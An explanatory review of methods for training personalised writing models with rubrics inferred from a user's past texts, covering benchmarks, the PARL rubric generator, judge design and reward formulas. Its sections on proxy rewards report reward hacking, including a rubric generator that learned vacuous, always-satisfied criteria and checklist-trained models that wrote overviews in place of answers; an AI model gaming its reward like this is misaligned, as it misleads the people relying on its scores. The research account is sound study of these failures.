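# Training personalised text generators on rubrics inferred from a user's writing

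## Background: personalised writing, rubrics, judges and reinforcement learning

Personalised text generation uses a language model to write a text as a particular person would want it. The text may be a product review in that person's name, a forum post, or an answer to a question the person has asked. To adapt a general-purpose model to one user, some researchers put samples of the user's past writing into the prompt, and some fine-tune the model on those samples. A newer approach is reinforcement learning, which requires a score for every draft the model writes but no ideal text for it to copy.

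A rubric, meaning a list of checkable statements about a text, can supply that score. One language model reads the user's past writing and lists the criteria the user seems to apply. A second model checks each new draft against the list, and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. Using a rubric is worth the extra step because matching personal taste has no single correct answer to score drafts against.

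### Why there is no answer key

Suppose a user has written forty reviews of kitchen equipment, and a model generates a kettle review for them. If the user has also reviewed the kettle, a program can count how many words the two reviews share. ROUGE, the most common family of such measures, counts shared single words and word sequences. But on another day, the same user might have opened with the slow boil instead of the loose lid. Both versions would be in character, but they might share few words. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* that overlap measures assume a single correct text and miss others that would suit the user equally well.

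Letting the user pick a favourite from several drafts is of limited help. Salemi and Zamani (2025) point out in *LaMP-QA* that the user sees only a few candidates, so the choice is one sample from a wide range of suitable texts.

Outside annotators can tell whether a kettle review is clear, but they don't know this user's preferences and must guess whether the user would like it. They have less to guess once the user has said what they want. Salemi and Zamani gave annotators the asker's own description of a need, together with two candidate answers, and pairs of annotators mostly chose the same one (a Cohen's kappa of 0.726, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). So annotators can check whether a text meets a requirement, but the requirement has to come from the user. The person who asked is still the most reliable evaluator, but bringing the same person back for repeated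 studies is expensive and often impossible.

### The LaMP, LongLaMP and LaMP-QA benchmarks

Most experiments in this field draw on three related datasets of user data. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first. Each entry contains an input, the output the user produced, and a profile of the same user's earlier items. In three of the seven tasks, the model predicts a label: which of two papers a researcher will cite, which of 15 tags a viewer will give a film, or how many stars accompany a review. In the other four, it writes a short text (a news headline, a paper title, an email subject line or a paraphrased tweet). Researchers can test models on users who were not in the training data or on later items from users who were.

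LaMP uses ROUGE to score its four writing tasks, and the scores are low. On headlines for new users, a small fine-tuned model scored 0.153 out of 1 on ROUGE-1 without the journalist's past headlines and 0.186 with the best selection of them. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) still calls LaMP the standard testbed and scores its writing tasks with ROUGE, though it leaves out the email task because the emails are not public.

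*LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) moved to whole texts: finishing an email, writing a scientific abstract from a title and keywords, writing a product review, and writing a Reddit post from its summary. In the review task, the model receives the product description, the user's star rating, a summary of the user's experience and a profile of about 34 other reviews on average. The score again measures word overlap with the user's own text. For new users, GPT-3.5 scored 0.275 on ROUGE-1 without the profile and 0.286 with it. We can't tell from these scores whether the past reviews barely helped or word overlap fails to capture most of the help.

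LaMP-QA replaced the reference text with a list of requirements. Salemi and Zamani took posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where a user writes a short question as the title and explains it underneath. The answering model receives the title as input and the user's earlier questions as the profile, but not the explanation. A language model extracts from the explanation the aspects that a good answer should cover, about five per question in the test set, and human annotators rated a sample of these extractions 4.9 out of 5. A judge model scores an answer 0, 1 or 2 on each aspect, and the final score is the average, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The benchmark holds about 24,300 training questions and 2,830 test questions on arts, lifestyle and society.

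The profiles carry information about their owners. Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, averaged 0.327 without a profile, 0.400 with the asker's profile and 0.281 with a random user's. The gain depends on the model, however. GPT-4o-mini rose only from 0.468 to 0.471 with the asker's profile, but reached 0.534 when a separately trained planner first predicted the aspects.

LaMP-QA is a useful but imperfect test of rubrics inferred from past writing. Its criteria come from the user's account of the current question, so they can be used to check criteria that a model has guessed from the history. But they mostly concern what an answer covers, and may omit the user's taste in tone or structure. They also omit needs that the user forgot to mention. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (2025) chose LaMP-QA over its two predecessors because it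 records what users expected instead of a single reference response, and *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) runs all its experiments on it. At least one alternative now exists. In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues looked for cases where an individual's choice went against the community's consensus, derived six factors of personal preference from them, and built a benchmark with 1,985 user profiles.

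### Policies, rubrics and judges

The policy is the language model that learns to write for users. The user history is the set of texts a user has written before, each paired with its task if known. For user $u$, the history is $\{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)\}$, where $y_i$ is the text the user wrote for task $x_i$.

A criterion is one checkable statement about a text, such as "names one concrete flaw". A rubric is a list of criteria, with or without weights. The rubric generator is the language model that infers a user's rubric from the history. The judge is the language model that decides how far a new text meets each criterion. Some papers call the judge a verifier.

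Qiu and colleagues use the simplest scoring rule. The judge answers yes or no on each of $m$ criteria, and the score is the share of yes answers:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\text{the text meets criterion } j]$$

A rubric for the kettle reviewer might have four criteria: the review names one concrete flaw, gives the price paid, compares the product with an older one, and stays under 150 words. With equal weights, a draft that meets all but the comparison criterion scores 0.75. This is a graded reward because it can take values between failure and success. Criteria that matter more to the user can be given larger weights so that they count for more in the score.

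Reinforcement learning uses these scores to train the writing model, called the policy. In each of many rounds, the policy writes a response to a prompt, a procedure assigns the response a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. This requires a way to compute the reward, but nobody has to write an ideal response. Training typically also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before training, by maximising $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Here $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most important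 algorithm for this subject, samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

### From learned preferences to rubrics

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The policy then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This works for any kind of text, but it combines many people's judgements of many qualities into one number, which doesn't show why a response scored well.

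Rewards can be stricter in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It is of limited use for personalised writing, because a program can confirm that a review has fewer than 150 words but not that it sounds like a particular user.

Rubric rewards, which spread in 2025, extend item-by-item checking to texts that no program can verify. A forerunner, Constitutional AI (2022), used a fixed set of written principles to guide a model's feedback on every prompt. The newer methods write separate criteria for each prompt. Shan and Shao (2026) report in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that, in Rubrics as Rewards, a weighted sum over such criteria can serve as the reward for GRPO.

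*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a closely related method. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote yes/no checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations and weighted each item. The same model then scored pairs of responses on every item, with help from a small program where an item could be checked exactly. The response with the higher weighted average was labelled the better of the pair. A 7-billion-parameter model was then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which is simpler than GRPO and needs only a preferred and a rejected response. Its score on InFoBench, a test of detailed instruction-following, rose from 78.1 to 84.1. Training with a leading reward model instead of checklists raised that score to 82.0 but lowered the average on IFEval, a test of format instructions, from 77.3 to 76.0. Of the feedback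 sources compared, only checklists improved results on all five benchmarks.

In both methods, the criteria depend only on the prompt, so two users who ask for the same kettle review would get the same rubric. Gains from prompt-level rubrics do not show that inferring a rubric from one person's history works.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Whatever its source, the reward is a proxy for what people actually care about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses $r^*(x,y)$ for this true objective, which nobody observes directly, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy reward, the score that training maximises. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving the true objective, or while worsening it. Some authors reserve the term for cases where the true objective gets worse. Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says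 that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the classic measurement of overoptimisation. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the ground truth in place of human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels, and the policy was trained against the proxies. As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

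They also found formulas for the fall in the gold score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. When the optimiser picks the best of $n$ samples, the gold score follows $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Under reinforcement learning, it follows $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Larger proxy models and more labels raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance.

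This older result concerns learned reward models, and its gold score came from another model, so it measures how far two models diverge under optimisation, not how far either diverges from human judgement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. The attainable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Further optimisation therefore stops increasing the gain once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$. The formula does not carry over directly to a user's history, which is not a set of comparisons, but it would be surprising if thirty or forty reviews could support unlimited optimisation.

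In rubric-based training, a reference judge provides a similar check. It is a stronger judge, or a panel of them, used to check the training judge's scores and never as the reward. Unlike the gold model's scores, which were correct by definition, its scores can be wrong about the user.

### The chain in five steps

Few published studies carry out the whole method, from a user's past texts to a trained policy, and much of the evidence comes from rubric-based training in other fields. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If a criterion is mistaken, a judge that applies it perfectly still returns a wrong score, and no later step corrects it.

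1. The system gathers the user history. It may cover the wrong kind of writing: forty reviews of kitchen equipment are a poor guide to how the same person would write to a landlord.
2. The rubric generator infers criteria from the history. It may mistake an accident for a preference, for instance "mentions late delivery" when three parcels happened to arrive late.
3. The judge gives a verdict on each criterion for each draft. It may be too lenient. The smallest judge that Salemi and Zamani tested, with 0.5 billion parameters, gave answers an average of 0.94 out of 1 and agreed with human choices between two answers 48% of the time, no better than a coin. A judge with 32 billion parameters gave an average of 0.44 and agreed 73% of the time.
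4. A formula combines the verdicts into one reward. Easy criteria may outvote the important one: under equal weights, the kettle draft above gets 0.75 even if the comparison with an older product is the thing this user cares about most.
5. The training algorithm updates the policy towards the drafts with higher rewards. It reinforces whatever scored well, including the judge's mistakes. In early trials of the checklist method, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports, models sometimes produced a high-level overview of a response in place of the response itself.

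## Inferring a user's criteria from past writing

Take the invented kitchen-equipment reviewer with forty reviews. Suppose the rubric generator reads the most recent ones and returns five criteria, each worth a fifth of the score:

1. The review names one concrete flaw.
2. It compares the product with one the reviewer owned before.
3. It opens with a sentence of under 12 words.
4. It uses no exclamation marks.
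5. It ends with who should not buy the product.

The list is plausible, but a language model can write a plausible list about anybody. The criteria might not fit most of the forty reviews. They might fit any decent review, and so carry no information about this reviewer. Or they might describe the reviews accurately but miss what the reviewer cares about.

PARL (Preference-Aware Rubric Learning), which Qiu and colleagues published in May 2026, tests criteria against the user's own texts and against machine-written imitations of them. These tests catch many criteria that the user's texts don't meet and many that the imitations meet just as well, but they can't establish whether the user cares about the criteria that pass.

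### From ten texts to a short list

PARL gives up to ten of the user's latest texts to a rubric generator, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. The prompt asks for ten criteria. Each must describe a single feature, allow a clear yes or no, hold in every text supplied, and capture something distinctive about the user. It must also concern how the user writes, not what they write about, so that a rubric drawn from kettle reviews still applies to a toaster review.

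The single-feature rule matters because the system next tests each criterion separately. If the generator merged "opens with a short sentence" and "uses no exclamation marks" into one criterion, the user would lose both because of a single long opening.

Write $\tilde H_u$ for the texts supplied and $\tilde R_u$ for the criteria drafted from them. A judge model checks each criterion against each of the user's texts, and the system keeps those that enough of the texts meet:

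$$R_u = \left\{ r_j \in \tilde R_u \;:\; \frac{1}{|\tilde H_u|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in \tilde H_u} \mathbb{1}[y_i \text{ meets } r_j] \ge \tau \right\}$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets how strict the filter is. Qiu and colleagues recommend a high value, such as 1.0, at which a single failure removes a criterion. If three of the ten kitchen reviews mention late delivery, that criterion scores 0.3 and is removed. A threshold of 1.0 also removes criteria for things the reviewer does often but not always.

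This filter needs no labels and no further effort from the user. It removes most criteria. Of the ten requested for each Amazon reviewer, an average of only 0.71 survived with the untrained 8-billion-parameter generator, and 1.81 with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When language models describe ten texts by one author, they evidently tend to make claims that at least one of the texts contradicts.

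Passing the filter is weak evidence on its own, because the judge checks the criteria against the same texts the generator used to draft them. A better test is whether the user's next text also meets the criteria. Qiu and colleagues ran this test on each user's most recent piece of writing.

### Training the generator against imitations

A criterion such as "discusses the product" would pass the filter for every reviewer on Amazon. To discourage criteria of this kind, Qiu and colleagues trained the rubric generator itself with reinforcement learning. They took a recent text by the user that the generator had not seen, $y_T$, and set it beside five machine-written texts for the same task. All five came from versions of Qwen3-8B:

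- the plain model, with no information about the user;
- the plain model with some of the user's past texts in its prompt;
- a version fine-tuned on users' texts;
- a version trained with GRPO to maximise word overlap with the user's real text;
- a version fine-tuned first and then trained with GRPO.

A good rubric should give the real text a higher score than any of them. The training objective expresses this as a product over the imitations $y'$:

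$$\Gamma(R_u)=\prod_{y'} \sigma\big(\kappa\,(S(y_T;R_u)-S(y';R_u))\big)$$

Here $S$ is the average probability that the judge assigns to "yes" across the criteria, which gives finer gradations than counting yes answers. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a lead of zero into 0.5, a large lead into nearly 1 and a large deficit into nearly 0. The constant $\kappa$, which Qiu and colleagues set to 20, makes small leads move the result further from 0.5.

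Suppose the kitchen reviewer's real toaster review meets all five criteria, each imitation misses one, and the judge is certain of every verdict. Each lead is then 0.2, each factor is $\sigma(4) \approx 0.98$, and the product is about 0.91. Every text would get full marks on a rubric made up of "discusses the product" and "is written in English", so each factor would be 0.5 and the product about 0.03. Because the factors multiply, a single good imitation lowers the product sharply. If four imitations each missed a criterion and the fifth met them all, the product would fall from 0.91 to about 0.46.

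There are two versions of the final reward. PARL-A multiplies $\Gamma$ by the real text's own score, and PARL-B leaves that score out:

$$R_A = \lambda\, C\, S(y_T;R_u)\,\Gamma(R_u), \qquad R_B = \lambda\, C\,\Gamma(R_u)$$

The constant $\lambda = 10$ only scales the reward. The factor $C = \min(1, |R_u|/2)$ halves the reward for a rubric with one surviving criterion and has no effect on rubrics with two or more. Under PARL-B, a rubric can earn a high reward even if the real text meets only 60% of it, provided the imitations do much worse. PARL-A reduces the reward in that case. The generator writes five candidate rubrics for each user, and GRPO compares them on this reward.

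### How far real texts lead the imitations

Qiu and colleagues tested the rubrics on 2,242 Amazon reviewers, 2,452 Reddit authors and 827 news headline writers. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged each text, which passed only if it met every criterion in its user's rubric. In the table below, coverage is the share of users left with at least one valid criterion. The lead is the pass rate of real texts minus the pass rate of texts from the best imitation method.

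| Rubric generator | Reviews: coverage | Reviews: lead | Reddit: coverage | Reddit: lead | Headlines: coverage | Headlines: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 8B | 49.1% | +0.001 | 75.0% | −0.007 | 66.9% | −0.012 |
| Untrained, 235B | 84.6% | +0.007 | 81.5% | +0.004 | 87.1% | −0.022 |
| PARL-0 | 100% | 0.000 | 100% | −0.031 | 100% | −0.001 |
| PARL-A | 99.3% | +0.026 | 99.9% | +0.078 | 99.0% | +0.018 |
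| PARL-B | 99.5% | +0.003 | 99.4% | +0.036 | 100% | +0.054 |

Training increased the share of reviewers for whom the small generator produced a usable rubric from half to nearly all.

PARL-A's lead of 0.026 on reviews needs careful interpretation, since it amounts to about 58 of 2,242 reviewers. Real reviews passed 93.1% of the time, and the best imitations, from the model that was fine-tuned and then trained with GRPO, passed 90.5%. Drafts from the plain model, which had no information about the user, passed only 27.2%. The rubrics therefore barely separate good imitations from real reviews, though they easily separate generic drafts from personalised ones.

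The gap narrows further when the criteria are counted individually, which is closer to how a graded reward would use them. Real reviews met 97.7% of PARL-A's criteria, the best imitations 96.9% and the plain model's drafts 56.5%. If these rubrics served as a reward, a policy starting from a generic model would have plenty of room to improve, but one already fine-tuned on users' texts would start close to the maximum.

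The real reviews' lead over imitations does not seem to depend on the generator having trained against the same imitators. Reviews from NextQuill and TagPR, two published personalisation methods whose outputs were not used to train the generator, passed PARL-A's review rubrics about 87% of the time, again less often than the real reviews did. A generator trained on reviews of books, films and television also produced rubrics that distinguished real reviews from imitations for unfamiliar reviewers of CDs and vinyl records.

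A more serious gap is that all the competing texts came from language models. Qiu and colleagues did not check whether one reviewer's real text fails another reviewer's rubric. A criterion like "uses casual language with frequent contractions" might separate people from models in general and fit thousands of reviewers. When plotted by meaning, the trained generators' criteria spread widely and formed distinct clusters, which suggests that the rubrics vary between users. Swapping rubrics between users would test this more directly.

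### Why PARL-0 accepted nearly everything

PARL-0 is the same generator trained without the comparison. Its reward is the score that the user's real text gets on the rubric, since a user's criteria should fit the user's own writing. The resulting rubrics were almost useless for telling real texts from imitations. On reviews, the real texts and those from every imitation method passed at least 99.8% of the time.

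The reward explains the failure. "Names one concrete flaw" is informative about the kitchen reviewer, but the next review might praise a flawless whisk, whereas any product review will meet "Discusses the product". Both criteria earn the full reward when the real text meets them, so a generator trained to maximise expected reward should choose the one that can't fail. The filter makes this worse, because vacuous criteria pass it too. PARL-0 ended up with ten valid criteria out of ten for the average reviewer, but they were so similar that they formed one dense cluster in the plot of meanings. Qiu and colleagues call this semantic collapse.

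Reward hacking usually happens in the writing model, but here it happened one step earlier, when the rubric generator raised its score by making the rubrics easier to satisfy. Checking only whether the user's own texts satisfy the inferred rubrics would have ranked PARL-0 first.

Reddit posts were a partial exception. When a model that saw none of the user's texts reasoned before writing, only 50.5% of its drafts passed PARL-0's rubrics, but without the reasoning step 97.2% passed. The pass rate for real posts was 95.4%, so the rubrics for Reddit posts weren't measuring anything specific to the user.

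Asking for more criteria causes a milder version of the same problem. When Qiu and colleagues changed $C$ to reward rubrics in proportion to their length, up to ten criteria, the average PARL-A rubric for reviewers grew from 4.0 valid criteria to 6.6. Its lead fell from +0.026 to −0.007 because the fine-tuned model's imitations passed more often than the real reviews.

### What each part contributes

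Qiu and colleagues also removed parts of PARL-A one at a time, using the Amazon reviews. Without reinforcement learning, the lead fell from 0.026 to 0.001 and coverage fell from 99.3% to 49.1%. Without the consistency check, the lead was 0.011 and coverage was 90.5%. This check is a filter, so it's odd that removing it left more users without criteria. Perhaps they dropped it only during training and still applied it to the finished rubrics.

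With no user history, the lead was −0.018. It was −0.007 with two past texts, 0.002 with five and 0.019 with eight. Someone with two reviews would therefore get a rubric that favours the imitations. The kitchen reviewer with forty reviews needs only ten recent ones to get most of the method's benefit. The study didn't test more than ten texts, so it doesn't show whether the other thirty reviews would help.

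A simpler alternative is to skip the rubric and have a judge read the user's past texts and rate a new one from 1 to 5. Qiu and colleagues tried this with the same 235-billion-parameter judge and the same histories. The ratings were reasonable on reviews. On Reddit posts, the judge rated generic model outputs above the user's real posts, and on headlines its scores showed no discernible pattern. This supports splitting the judgement into criteria, but the comparison is uneven because PARL's generator had been trained to favour real texts over imitations, whereas the holistic judge had no training for the task. The untrained rubric generators are a fairer comparison, and they also did poorly on Reddit and headlines. PARL's advantage may therefore come more from training than from the rubric format.

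Qiu and colleagues built PARL to evaluate personalised text. They don't use its rubrics as a reward for a writing model in either the main experiments or the appendices. They use GRPO to train the rubric generator and some of the imitators, but they reward the imitators with measures such as word overlap. They leave personalised alignment, which would include training a policy to suit each user, as an open question. PARL is evidence that a model can infer discriminating criteria from ten texts, but they didn't test whether a policy trained on those criteria would write better for the user.

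### Learning from choices, summaries and questions

Some systems start from a user's choices between responses instead of finished texts. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that is given the user's earlier queries, each with a response the user preferred and one they rejected. From these the model writes a short persona for the present situation, derives weighted criteria from it, and scores the candidate responses. The criteria can change from one query to the next, whereas PARL produces one rubric per user. For example, a person may want brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation.

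P-GenRM's training has three stages. The model first imitates worked examples of the whole evaluation. It then learns by GRPO with the reward $\alpha \cdot PR + \beta \cdot OR$, where $OR$ is 1 if the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. The other term, $PR$, is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation covers the user's explicit preferences, which the user stated or which, in some cases, are synthetic. The last stage adds progressively harder pairs and drops $PR$.

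The most interesting difference from PARL is the $PR$ term, which Zhang and colleagues use to reward the model for recovering users' stated preferences, so that it can later work for users who haven't stated any. PARL has no such term because the datasets don't record what the reviewers wanted.

P-GenRM can also score a response by generating several sets of criteria for the user, averaging their scores, and adding the average score implied by the preferences of similar users. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods on benchmarks for personalised reward models, and about 3% more from this extra scoring. Using similar users' preferences should help when a user has a short history, but it also makes the score less personal. For example, if the users most similar to the kitchen reviewer all like exclamation marks, the reviewer's drafts will score higher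 for using them.

A text summary of the user can take the place of a rubric. In *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) train one model to summarise each user's preferences, characteristics and past conversations, and a reward model to predict from that summary which response the user will prefer. They train the two models together, so the summariser learns which details improve the prediction. Their method, PLUS, improved reward-model accuracy by 11–77% over a standard model that treats all users as having the same preferences. The summaries also helped GPT-4o, which was not part of the training. Its responses with a summary won 72% of comparisons against its default responses.

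A summary can include details that don't fit a yes/no criterion, such as "has small children and little counter space". But a learned reward model still produces the final score, without an explanation.

*PREFINE* (2025) needs no training. A language model plays the user, based on a persona description, and writes three to five criteria for stories, which then guide rounds of critique and revision. The quality of the criteria depends on how well the persona describes the person.

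#### How much the true criteria are worth

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps a judge to know a user's actual requirements. They used the test questions from LaMP-QA, where the requirements come from the askers' own explanations. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one meant to meet the requirements and one meant to avoid them. A reward model then had to pick the answer that met the requirements.

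Without any information about the asker, the best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72.4% of the time on arts questions, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. With the true requirements and the asker's profile, its accuracy rose to 97.8%, 99.1% and 98.6%. These higher figures are probably slightly inflated, since Gemini 3 Flash had also written the answers to fit or avoid those requirements, but a gap of more than 20 points leaves much room for better criteria to improve accuracy.

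Scoring above 70% without knowing the user seems surprisingly high, since guessing would give 50%. Ma and colleagues attribute the score to overlap between personal requirements and general good sense. One asker's requirements, for example, included advice on communicating with a supervisor, which any sensible answer might have covered. A difference in overall quality may also explain part of the score. Human annotators rated the chosen answers between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55. Ma and colleagues treat the two sets as equal in general quality, but a reward model could exploit a difference of that size. Simple classifiers given only function words, or only features such as sentence length and punctuation, also distinguished chosen from rejected answers 61–65% of the time.

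When Ma and colleagues added ten of the asker's earlier questions to the reward models' input, accuracy fell on average. They then trained a planner, as Salemi and Zamani had done, to predict the requirements from the new question and the history. With these predictions, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no history, but they remained much less accurate than with the true requirements. This is some of the most direct evidence that it's worth turning a history into criteria before judging responses. It also suggests that the inferred criteria miss much of what the asker wanted.

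The planner was trained on thousands of questions whose askers had explained their needs, so it could learn how a user's history relates to those needs. PARL's generator lacks this advantage because a collection of product reviews contains no such explanations.

Ma and colleagues then used six of the reward models, without giving them profiles or criteria, to train a small policy each, and scored the policies against the true requirements. InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate of the six at picking answers, at 48.5–59.0%, yet its policy came second with a score of 0.329, compared with about 0.136 for the untrained model. InternLM2-20B was right 63–67% of the time, but its policy came last, at 0.077. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, and the training included no penalty for drifting from the original model. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a reward that ranks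 finished texts well, as PARL's rubrics do, will also train a policy well.

### Writing habits and preferences

A user's past texts show how that user writes, so the texts are much better evidence of how a policy should write in the user's name than of how it should write something for the user to read.

PARL's prompts are designed for writing in the user's name. One sample criterion in the Reddit prompt describes an author who capitalises inconsistently and often writes "i" in lower case. That could be a fair criterion for a post that should pass as the author's own, but it would make no sense for an answer to the author's question about a tax form.

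Even when a model is ghostwriting, a user's writing habits may not be preferences. Qiu and colleagues illustrate their method with a film reviewer whose rubric has three criteria: casual language full of contractions, loose run-on sentences, and a tendency to judge films by entertainment value, pacing and suitability for families. The last criterion reflects some of what the reviewer values in a film. The run-on sentences might be part of a voice the reviewer likes, or they might come from typing quickly on a phone. A reviewer who asked a model for help might want tidier sentences. If the criteria had equal weights, the rubric would penalise a tidier draft as heavily as one that ignored pacing and suitability for families.

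PARL's training may make this confusion worse. The margin $\Gamma$ rewards any feature that the real text has and the imitations lack. Language models write clean, well-punctuated prose by default, so slips and untidy habits help distinguish the author's text from the imitations, whether or not the author likes them. Qiu and colleagues did not measure how many of their criteria describe such features.

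A person's writing can also show no trace of some of their preferences. The kitchen reviewer might love to see a table of boiling times but never have had the patience to make one. If nothing in the texts suggests a criterion, it won't be drafted, and no filter can recover it. Preference pairs can reveal such a preference, because a user can recognise a good table without having made one, but only if they are shown a table.

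The five criteria for the kitchen reviewer differ in how safely they carry over from writing to reading:

| Criterion | What the past reviews show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Names one concrete flaw | The reviewer looks for faults and reports them | Whether a draft should still name one when the product has no obvious fault |
| Compares with a product owned before | The reviewer judges by experience | Whether a comparison with a product they never owned is any use to them |
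| Opens with a sentence under 12 words | A regular habit of style | Whether they would notice a 15-word opening |
| Uses no exclamation marks | They never use them in reviews | Whether they dislike them or merely don't need them |
| Ends with who should not buy it | They think about readers unlike themselves | Whether they want this in advice written only for them |

If the task is to write a new review in the reviewer's name, all five are reasonable guesses. If it is to write a buying guide for the reviewer to read, the concrete flaw probably still matters, the short opening probably doesn't, and the closing warning needs rewording because the only reader is the person deciding whether to buy. A rubric generator that is given only the forty reviews can't make these distinctions.

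The user knows whether the inferred criteria are right, and a rubric is short enough to show them. Nam and colleagues see it as a strength that users can read their summaries and have more control over the result, and five plain criteria are even easier to check. The kitchen reviewer could strike out the sentence-length rule in a few seconds. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that only the user can define their own preferences, but their experiments rely on archived reviews, posts and headlines, and they did not ask the people who wrote those texts whether the inferred criteria were right.

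## Turning the judge's verdicts into a graded reward

Suppose the kitchen reviewer leaves the five equally weighted criteria as they are, and a policy writes four drafts of a toaster review in the reviewer's name. The judge answers yes or no on every criterion:

| Criterion | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Draft D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names one concrete flaw | yes | yes | no | no |
| Compares with a product owned before | no | yes | no | no |
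| Opens with a sentence under 12 words | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Uses no exclamation marks | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ends with who should not buy it | yes | no | yes | no |
| **Score** | **0.8** | **0.6** | **0.6** | **0.4** |

B and C tie, even though B includes a criticism and a comparison with an old toaster. C opens and closes the way this reviewer does but contains no criticism. The judge's output and the formula that combines it determine whether B and C should tie and whether A should beat both.

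### Yes or no, a scale, or a probability

A yes/no verdict doesn't record how well a text meets a criterion. A's flaw might be "the crumb tray sticks" and B's "it takes some getting used to", and a lenient judge would accept both. A scale such as the 0–2 one Salemi and Zamani used for LaMP-QA can give them different scores. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge award any part of a criterion's weight.

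Finer reward scales don't always give better training results. In *CoRPO* (2025), using a 4-point scale instead of a 0–10 scale raised the average score over 16 samples from 0.37 to 0.56 on tasks like those in training. The share of tasks solved at least once in 16 tries fell from 0.85 to 0.83. The 4-point scale used the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, so the gain may come partly from preventing the judge from giving a neutral score.

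PARL's training used the judge's probability of answering "yes" instead of a scale. It can be computed from the probabilities the model assigns to the words "Yes" and "No" as its next word:

$$p_j = \sigma\big(\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})\big) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

The same method works for ratings. The judge in *Judging the Judges* (2026) rates a response from 1 to 5, and the reward uses the expected rating. If the judge gives a 60% probability to a 3 and 40% to a 4, the expected rating is 3.4.

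Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared written verdicts and yes/no probabilities with a probe, a small linear classifier that predicts the verdict from the judge model's internal activations. They trained the probe on GPT-4o's verdicts. On science questions, they measured agreement with GPT-4o by macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal importance. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.443 with written verdicts, 0.449 with probabilities and 0.835 with the probe. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were 0.609, 0.756 and 0.864. As a reward for GRPO, the smaller judge's probe raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. With written verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long.

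For personal rubrics, the probe needs thousands of labelled verdicts, and it learns the labeller's mistakes. Plain probabilities need no labels. If the judge gave B's vague flaw a probability of 0.6 and was certain about everything else, B would score 0.52 and fall behind C. That seems fair here, but a probability measures how sure the judge is, which may have little to do with how much the reviewer would mind.

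### One call or many

The judge can check each criterion in a separate call, return all the verdicts in one call, or read the whole rubric and return a single overall rating. For eight drafts and five criteria, the first option takes 40 calls and each of the other two takes eight.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) called the judge once per criterion. Each training run took about 26 hours, most of it spent on judging, even though a fast external service ran the judge. The extra calls may add little accuracy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) asked for all the verdicts in one call and found, on a medical sample, that grading each criterion separately changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 percentage points.

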